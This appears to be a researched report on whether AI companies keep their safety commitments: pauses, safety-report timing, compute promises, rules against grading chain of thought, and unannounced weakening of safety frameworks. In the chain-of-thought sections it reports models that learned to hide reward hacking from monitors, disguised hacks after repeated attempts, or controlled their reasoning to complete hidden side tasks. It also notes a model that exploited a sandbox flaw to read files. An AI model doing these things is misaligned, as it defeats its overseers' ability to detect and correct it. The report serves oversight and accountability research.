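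OpenAI reported that the slowdown still brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covered. The company has little obvious reason to invent these burdens. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI spent them building safeguards that it knew how to build. The episode is good evidence that a threshold can make a company wait for achievable safeguards. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept an open-ended halt if it had no solution in sight.

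### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to give researchers time to develop new protections. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Dario Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse, but it does not by itself address the risks of training and internal use, where the summer's hacking incidents began.

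The two delay promises in Anthropic's policy probably didn't require this step. One depends on Anthropic having a clear lead, which would be hard to claim so soon after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The other depends on strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful. Anthropic appears to have used its freedom to pause, which version 3.1 states explicitly. It had done something similar in April, when it restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners.

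These decisions are evidence that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. They also fit Karnofsky's claim that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. But no one can enforce conditions for ending a voluntary delay. If Anthropic released the model in January with the new protections unfinished, it might disappoint people without breaking its policy.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This suggests that investors need not punish a brief pause in the way Hermle and Leicht predicted. They may have taken the delay as a sign of a very capable model, or expected six weeks to make little difference. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise can't show that investors would welcome a long pause.

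Karnofsky wrote in February that no frontier company would unilaterally slow down "by a significant amount" because of this sort of policy. OpenAI's summer slowdown comes closest to a counterexample, but it lasted only a few weeks, which may not count as significant. Neither company has yet faced the harder case, in which the safeguards could take years and a rival is ready to overtake it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes principles for legislation that would bind rivals as well. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development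 by 15 January 2027. That deadline is four days after the six-week delay is due to end.

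## Promises about safety reports, research resources and training practice

Pausing a model is a rare decision. Companies more often make promises that staff have to carry out repeatedly, such as publishing a safety report with each launch, giving safety researchers enough computing power, or following a rule in every training run. A company can break these promises by doing nothing, so U in the enforcement model is close to zero. The promises differ mainly in p. Anyone can see that a report is missing, but only staff can see that a research team lacks chips or that engineers have set up a training run wrongly.

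### Late and missing safety reports

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to publish a report on every significant new public model release, covering its safety tests and limitations. The text set no deadline, though a report is most useful on launch day, before people start to rely on the model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card 22 days later. Google explained that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow once the model was generally available. The card was early by that standard, because the model did not become generally available until 17 June, when Google also published the full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). But the public was using the experimental version before the card appeared, and was exposed to any dangers the card would have described. That August, sixty British parliamentarians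 accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and published no system card for it, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. Two days later, OpenAI launched a stronger model, o3, and published its system card the same day. OpenAI had promised reports for "significant" releases, and its reading of that promise is reasonable, but it alone decided which releases counted as significant.

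xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and took 42 days to publish xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, had said that xAI tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not released the results. This delay mattered more than Google's because of what the card contained. It reported that Grok 4 significantly exceeded human experts in biology, which xAI considered the area of highest concern. For six weeks, people could use the model without knowing this.

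xAI did better a month later with its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which it published on 19 September, the day the model launched. The card includes results from tests xAI ran before release on a nearly finished version.

By contrast, Google's reporting on Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, became less complete. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* the day the first version launched. The February 2026 update, which the Midas Project challenged, had no card of its own. If Gallagher is right that the update already ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, users had an undocumented frontier model for seven days, until Google published that model's card.

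| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as experimental | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | Never published |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
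| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | None of its own; Gemini 3.1 Pro card on 19 February | 7 days, if both used the same model |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September 2026, to follow "soon" | 13 October 2026 | 13 days at most |

Google and OpenAI defended these omissions by arguing that their promises did not cover a release that was experimental, was not at the frontier, or ran on a model they had already tested. Each argument has some merit, but each company decided for itself whether its promise applied. Promises to publish are easy to check only when everyone agrees which releases they cover.

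### Is prompt publication now normal?

The promise to publish a safety report when a model is released seems to be kept for flagship models. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June 2026, critics immediately quoted page 13 of its system card, Understanding AI reported. The Fable 5.1 card has the same date as the model's release and is more than 200 pages long.

Google's timing for Gemini 4 Argon is harder to judge. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced on 30 September that the model was "rolling out soon". Google described its safety work on 13 October, so the report was late only if customers got the model before then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more extensive than the April 2025 card. It has more than 90 pages and covers subjects including outside testing, misuse and loss of control.

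The reports also include findings a company might prefer to omit. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents. It also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its sandbox during an outside test to read files elsewhere on the system, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, so even a prompt and candid card depends largely on the company's own tests.

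It is difficult to credit this improvement to norms alone, because SB 53's reporting duty has applied since January 2026. But some of the improvement came earlier. xAI published its Grok 4 Fast card ten days before Governor Newsom signed the bill, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November 2025, the same month as the model.

A common industry practice can also acquire legal force without a new statute. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge negligence by comparing a company's conduct with that of similar companies. If nearly every developer publishes safety tests at launch, a plaintiff could point to a missing report after an accident. The plaintiff would still have to connect the omission to the harm, so the legal risk is greater for skipped tests than for late reports.

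The remaining weak spot is updates and lesser models. SB 53 covers a "substantially modified" model, but the company decides first whether a change is substantial. Google's handling of Deep Think came six weeks after the law took effect.

### Framework deadlines

Several Seoul signatories kept their promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Wildeford, writing from Paris, saw the flurry of announcements as a sign that the industry was serious about voluntary commitments.

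xAI met the date only in form. Its February draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and promised a fuller version within three months. That version came in August, about six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after xAI's own. Grok 4 therefore launched when xAI had no finished framework against which anyone could judge the release.

xAI's finished framework included the rule against releasing a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models do. Unless the framework had an exception for coding models, the release broke the rule, and a reader could tell this from the framework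 and the score, without inside information.

The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just under the limit, so the result doesn't show whether xAI would have held the model back at 51 percent.

Other signatories missed the deadline. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still urged Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, to publish full frameworks, about seventeen months after they were due. The institute criticised Z.ai for relying on government regulation instead of its own safety planning, and Mistral's leaders for playing down severe risks.

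Alibaba and DeepSeek, the only two of the nine companies in the index that had not signed the Seoul commitments, had no framework either. Five of the seven signatories had published one. This is consistent with a public promise having some effect, but companies that already planned to write a framework were probably also more willing to sign.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for superalignment, its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. This was unusually specific, because most commitments to safety research mention no amount.

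The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20 percent applied only to the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company was growing quickly. To use invented figures, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 in the following year and doubled its use every year after that. It would use 1,500 units over the four years, and the promised 20 would be 1.3 percent of the total. The wording also allowed OpenAI to supply most of the computing in the final year.

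OpenAI dissolved the team before that period ended, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

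OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its wider research. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could argue that the promise isn't yet due. It could also argue that computing for other alignment researchers counts towards it. This defence would be stronger if OpenAI had promised to publish a running total. Without one, outsiders learned of the shortage from departing staff and anonymous sources, and only after the team had collapsed.

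Later commitments do not include such numbers. The Seoul signatories promised to keep investing in their ability to manage risks but did not specify an amount. Cheng pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers some of the company's highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. Anthropic publishes a great deal of alignment research, so the missing goal is not evidence that it spends little on it. But a company that sets no goal for a field can cut its spending there without breaking a promise.

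Computing for safety is easier to protect when the company's normal operations require it, as with the monitoring that OpenAI added in 2026. As long as the company requires monitoring to run its models, the monitoring budget grows with their use. A safety research team has to ask for its share of computing and compete with projects that may bring in revenue much sooner.

### Why developers try not to grade a model's reasoning

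Monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, work best if developers don't train the model to change that reasoning, even when it contains something bad.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the software scores only the finished work, making the reasoning look innocent does not directly raise the model's score. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning may then include things that would lose points in the model's answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

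A model penalised for those passages can avoid the penalty by no longer misbehaving, or by misbehaving without writing about it. If the second earns a higher score, training will tend to produce it.

OpenAI's researchers tested this in *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025. They used GPT-4o as a monitor to read a stronger model's reasoning and look for reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. This was much more effective than monitoring only actions and answers. The researchers then included the monitor's assessment in the training score. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved, but after more training they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

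In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a test in which repeated attempts helped the model disguise reward hacking from a training monitor. Researchers took examples that the monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to look less suspicious. After one rewrite, the monitor still flagged all of them often enough to count as a severe problem. When the model could read the monitor's explanations and make up to 50 attempts, about 40 percent of the examples fell below that level. Anthropic considered this second condition unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against these monitors.

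Anthropic therefore keeps its main monitors out of training. When a monitor detects a problem, staff build a separate test that reproduces it, then train the model on material separate from both the monitor and the test. The monitors' findings still influence training, but the model never receives a score directly from a monitor.

### Accidents at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

All three companies have broken this rule by mistake. The clearest measurement comes from Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes a small training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model.

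According to the passage Cheng quotes from Google's report, language associated with reward hacking fell by 61 percent during the run, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking rose by 26 percent. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought its behaviour was improving. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, from 1,000 to 1,260 for example, the number the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459.

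One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a flagship model, but the penalty is the most likely cause. Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring software no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

In its April assessment, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to scoring software in about 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The error affected computer use, office tasks and a few science and engineering tasks. It had also affected the released models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how the models reasoned.

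Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases. A separate error affected less than 0.01 percent of samples near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The Opus 4 case seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should avoid training against the chain of thought. Redwood adds in Anthropic's defence that the company relied little on readable reasoning in its safety case, and so had not made it a top priority.

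The same article praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. In some training for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the models that graded the work could read the reasoning. Even specialists following the subject closely could not tell from outside which company was keeping to the rule.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings before publication. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80 percent of the added concern.

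The remaining concern is about rare events. Suppose the model had written about wanting power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader had marked it down only in those. The model could have learned to leave out such remarks without any change in the overall measure. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3 percent. OpenAI couldn't share the total amount of training because the figure is commercially sensitive, which made it harder for an outsider to rule out suppression.

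### Turning the rule into an automatic check

OpenAI found its mistake by building a system that automatically detects when training software has access to a model's reasoning, then running it on past training. This is a step from a habit towards a built-in control, because nobody has to remember to check. How firm the control becomes depends on what happens after a detection. A system that sends an alert raises p inside the company, but someone still has to stop the run. A system that blocks a run from starting until engineers remove the access would also raise U.

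Redwood thought Anthropic could have found its larger error in a few hours by examining 100 random samples of what the scoring software received. The error affected 8 percent of episodes, so the chance that all 100 samples would be clean is about 0.02 percent. If the smaller error affected one sample in 10,000, the same inspection would have had only about a 1 percent chance of finding it. The inspector would also have had to know that exposed reasoning was a fault, which apparently wasn't clear when Anthropic trained Opus 4.

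Redwood's proposed automatic test can cover far more cases. Software takes a finished attempt, changes only the written reasoning and scores the attempt again. If the score moves by more than its normal random variation, the scoring software is probably reading the reasoning. Redwood estimated that building a process to catch most faulty training tasks in advance would take a couple of person-weeks. That is very little work for a company that trains frontier models, so the repeated errors look more like the result of unclear responsibility than of a decision to save money.

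An automatic check protects only against direct grading of a model's reasoning. Models can also learn from the written reasoning of earlier models, including models whose training had gone wrong. Rewards for polished answers can change how a model reasons, even if the scoring software has no access to the reasoning. Redwood therefore warns companies and activists against focusing too much on this one rule.

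A company could follow the training rule and still have reasoning that its monitors can't rely on, because a model may also be able to control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any other current model on a test created after Google released the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

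## How safety frameworks are revised and how much change goes unannounced

Companies changed several of the promises in the previous sections while those promises were in force, and they differed in how they disclosed the changes. Meta listed its weaker release rule in a changelog, while xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty without explanation. How a company revises its framework matters because auditors and regulators mostly hold it to the current text.

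### Who approves a revision and what record it leaves

Anthropic's board must approve revisions to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to publish the new text "before any changes take effect" and to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the company to publish a new version "prior to or on" the day it takes effect, so Anthropic no longer has to give advance notice. The changelog doesn't mention this change.

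Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for a review at least once a year, or sooner if the company has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that staff are following it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the updated text, but the clause does not name them or require their approval.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns oversight of the framework to the company's Safety Advisory Group. In a separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to draft a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the framework in a way that matters under the EU's Code of Practice, and to update the framework "as appropriate". An update could tighten or loosen a rule that staff broke.

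SB 53 sets a thirty-day deadline for justifying material changes to a safety framework. Companies that sign the EU Code must keep a changelog of how and why their framework changed and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Zhu found nineteen revisions between labelled versions and sorted them by the record that the company left:

| Record | What a reader gets | Revisions | Companies |
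|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | A marked-up copy showing every edit | 5 | Anthropic |
| Itemised list | Separate entries for individual changes | 6 | Anthropic (2), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Narrative | Prose about the revision, usually a blog post | 4 | Google DeepMind (2), Anthropic, Naver |
| None | Only the new text | 4 | xAI |

The version list on Anthropic's website shows redlines for five of its eight revisions, but none for the largest, version 3.0. That version's two-sentence changelog entry calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post for a summary.

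Companies sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file under the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, but two in Meta's framework were material. By late March 2025, Meta had deleted words that brought models into scope if they merely matched the best existing ones, but it still called the document version 1.1.

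The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu collected the documents, the first three were no longer on the site that hosts the framework. According to one entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models". Without the old text, a reader can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

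### How Zhu measured silent change

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how much of a revision readers could learn about from the company's own account of it. Seven of the twelve developers with a framework had published more than one version. Zhu traced twelve revisions in full. Eight came with a list or narrative of the changes, while xAI's four came with no account.

1. Break the older document into commitments. A commitment is any statement in which the company undertakes to do something, whether it "must" or only "may".
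2. Find the matching passage in the newer document, and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added the commitment, or moved it to another document. A commitment that became both stronger and weaker counts as weakened.
3. Decide whether the change is material. It is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how firm the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" counts, but dropping an illustration after "for example" does not.
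4. Compare each material change with the company's account. The change is announced if someone who read only the account would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account points to the commitment, or to a specific group of commitments, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent.

This produced 710 commitment instances, each of them one commitment in one revision, so the same promise can appear several times.

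Microsoft's longer review interval is an example of a partly announced change. The changelog entry read "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader would know that the interval had changed, but not that it had doubled.

Zhu calculates two silent revision rates, which treat partly announced changes differently:

Strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) / all material changes

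Lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

### Anthropic's version 3.0 as a worked case

Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. It announced 28 of the changes, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate of unannounced change, which includes the partly announced changes, is 58/86, or 0.67. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 27/86, or 0.31.

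| Commitment in version 2.2 | What became of it | What Anthropic told readers | Zhu's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a model's weights if it cannot secure them well enough | Removed | That it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" | Announced |
| Run a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute | Replaced by Risk Reports every three to six months | The new schedule, but not the loss of the compute trigger | Partly announced |
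| Keep a list of abilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | Nothing | Silent |
| Plan audits of the security programme | Replaced by a general statement in the Frontier Compliance Framework | Nothing about the move | Silent |

The first row shows that the coding is fairly generous. Anthropic's post on version 3.0 does not mention deleting weights, but Zhu counts the change as announced because the post explains that the company was loosening commitments of this kind. The post also explains at length why the company dropped its general promise to pause.

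By Zhu's count, Anthropic's changelog entry and post did not clearly identify about two-thirds of the material changes, which suggests that the company did not keep its promise in version 2.2 to record "any differences". Readers can compare both versions on Anthropic's website, but the company had promised a record of the differences as well as the texts.

### Two-thirds of changes on the strict rule, three in ten on the lenient

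| Revision | Record | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
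| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

xAI isn't in the table because the rates compare changes with an account, and xAI published none. The least transparent company therefore does not affect the headline figures. If all 88 of its material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

Lists had a lower strict rate than narratives (61 percent against 70 percent), but eight revisions are too few to distinguish this gap from chance. Zhu found that accounts with more separate items tended to leave less unannounced (a rank correlation of −0.58). But the correlation nearly disappears (−0.13) when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover, so it doesn't show that more detailed lists work better.

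The evidence for redlines is clearer, though it comes from a single revision. Zhu separately traced version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, but the written accounts published with it did not fully identify two of them.

### Weakenings and how companies describe them

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 percent) weakened them, counting removals and moves to other documents. The 230 include 54 changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, which Zhu always counts as weakenings. Without those 54, the share falls to 70 percent.

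It also leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up 48 percent of all material changes. So the companies mostly weakened their existing promises but also added new ones, with Meta alone adding 57 in its 2026 revision. The count doesn't show whether the new promises make up for the weakened ones, because removing a rule about deleting weights counts the same as removing a minor reporting duty.

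On the strict rule, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient rule the gap almost disappears, at 33 percent against 30 percent. The breakdown shows why:

| Type of change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakenings (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthenings (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |

Companies left weakened commitments out of their changelogs about as often as strengthened ones, but they described the weakened ones more vaguely. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that people who write a changelog may record the themes they had in mind and overlook the individual promises affected, but that would not explain why the descriptions of weakenings are vaguer. The second, which fits the pattern better, is that organisations may publicise what they add and say less about what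 they loosen. Zhu does not infer intent, and notes that the writers may be promoting the new measures they worked on.

The pattern is suggestive but not firmly established. It appears in seven of the eight revisions that had an account, but the gap was only two points in Anthropic's version 3.0, and OpenAI's revision contained just two strengthenings. Zhu's significance test for the overall gap treats each change as independent, although changes in the same revision share writers and an account.

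The strict rate did not fall after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It was 60 percent for the three revisions before then and 67 percent for the five after. The two groups include different companies, so comparing them is weak evidence of the law's effect. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both periods. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, and Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. SB 53 requires companies to justify their changes, but they can do this without listing them.

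### Lost numbers and a new exemption

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed this to a model that "has been used" to make progress accelerate substantially "from historical rates". According to Zhu, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the accompanying post by Flynn, King and Dragan, described the capability levels as "sharpened".

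Under Zhu's rules, removing the "2x" is not material by itself, because it was only an example. But the revision also removed the base years, which had allowed outsiders to measure the acceleration. Dropping "can" may matter even more, because the threshold now depends on an acceleration that has already happened. Version 3.1 keeps this wording.

xAI made a similar change when it dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty. Under the new rule, xAI judges whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". Anyone with the test results could have shown that xAI had broken the old rule, but only xAI can apply the new one.

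A footnote introduced in OpenAI's 2025 revision says that versions OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safeguards. The twelve-item changelog doesn't mention this exemption. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warns readers not to use the list as a changelog because it is incomplete.

### How far the figures can be trusted

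Zhu wrote the coding rules, made the final decisions and held the hypothesis being tested. Claude models did much of the coding, including the checks on it, and no other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote some of the frameworks in the study.

Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. Their codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less closely on whether the company had announced it. Agreement scores on that question were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers commonly require for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

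The lenient rate is more sensitive to such judgements than the strict rate. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. However, the strict rate depends on treating a vague announcement as no announcement.

The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the company announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

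The study has no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusual for company policies. It also covers only texts, and a company might weaken a written promise without changing what it does.

### Scoring the documents themselves

A framework can lose many commitments and still be stronger than its rivals, so it also helps to compare what the frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and explained all 780 scores in an appendix. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8.

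These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice in managing risk. But a company that matched the highest score on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by copying one another. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it has since replaced. The scorers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write G42's framework, which may make G42's third place less impressive.

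Two companies revised their frameworks while the scoring was under way, and Stelling and colleagues compared the versions:

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Commits to outside attacks on its safeguards | "May" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
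| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Safety cases "will be updated" after new attacks and threat analysis | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Lists the evidence it will monitor after release | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" |

The changes lowered both companies' scores on several criteria. This supports Zhu's finding that existing promises tend to weaken, but the two studies are not fully independent because Zhu used some of these examples to calibrate the coding.

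Stelling and colleagues also describe a change with more worrying timing. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them. The draft was not yet binding, and xAI may have had other reasons to drop the thresholds. But it gave none, so readers can't rule out that it removed a limit because its model had exceeded it.

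### When a weaker rule is a better one

Companies wrote their first frameworks with almost no experience, so some of the rules were bound to be bad. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 of its framework gives some plausible examples. The company had treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running as a trigger for stricter safeguards. It later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require them, so it made the ability a trigger for further testing instead. It also found that testing every three months led teams to favour frequent tests over good ones.

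Stelling and colleagues accept that some loosening may reflect this kind of learning. It probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. If companies had just guessed wrong, some of the original rules would probably have been too lax and others too strict, but companies weakened 230 existing commitments and strengthened only 76. The early drafters may have been too ambitious on the whole, and companies may have corrected lax rules by adding new ones. But commercial pressure also pushes towards weaker rules, and the counts alone can't separate these causes.

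Learning also doesn't justify an unclear account of the changes, since a company that has found a better rule has good reason to explain it. For example, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged it an improvement overall, mainly because of tighter security and new, lower capability levels. Google DeepMind's list of changes clearly identified eight of the ten strengthened commitments but none of the six weakened ones.

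### Zhu's proposal to list every material change

Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Under SB 53 and the EU Code, a line such as "adjusting the update cadence" could arguably be enough to disclose a change.

The company could list its changes with little effort, because it already has both versions and knows what it meant to change. The list would also show auditors what the company used to promise. In the enforcement model, a list raises R, the company's loss from revising a promise, because criticism is more likely when people can see what the company gave up.

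Deciding what counts as material would be harder. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory" and didn't consider them significant changes to substance, but Zhu coded four of them as weakenings. A company that made this judgement itself could leave out the changes critics most wanted to see.

A redline avoids the problem by showing every edit, which is why Zhu would accept one. But it doesn't show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken the commitments, and it is nearly useless for a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, where almost every line is new. A table matching each old commitment to its replacement would be more useful there. Zhu produced one for version 3.0 from outside the company, so Anthropic could have produced one too.

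The EU could test the idea without a new law, because its AI Office already receives each update from the companies that signed the Code and could compare the versions itself. A complete list would let people see when a company weakened its framework, but it would not stop the company from doing so.

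## Whether norm-held commitments have weakened faster

Companies have weakened or dropped several promises that rested only on norms, most visibly their promises to pause, while continuing to run filters, watermarks and access controls. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives a reason to expect this. Rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, so competition tends to weaken voluntary commitments. But a few memorable cases can't establish that norm-held commitments weaken faster. That would require counting both the failures and the promises that could have failed, and estimating how many failures nobody noticed.

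The testable claim is that a commitment resting on norms is more likely to weaken or lapse in a given year than one held in place by a built-in control, an outside check, a law or an internal body.

### Counting failures per commitment-year

A commitment-year is one commitment in force for one year, so ten commitments observed for four years make 40 commitment-years. For each kind of commitment, the yearly failure rate is

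r = (weakenings + lapses) / commitment-years

If the rate stays constant, half of the commitments will have failed at least once after

half-life = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r

When a law replaces a voluntary promise, or the company that made it stops building frontier models, the promise should be removed from the count rather than recorded as a failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers observe 40 commitment-years of norm-held promises and find 8 failures, a rate of 0.20 a year and a half-life of about 3.5 years. In 40 commitment-years of promises with built-in controls, they find 2 failures, a rate of 0.05 a year and a half-life of about 14 years. The norm-held promises seem to fail four times as fast, but even that difference could be luck. If both kinds failed equally often, ten failures would still split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11 percent of the time.

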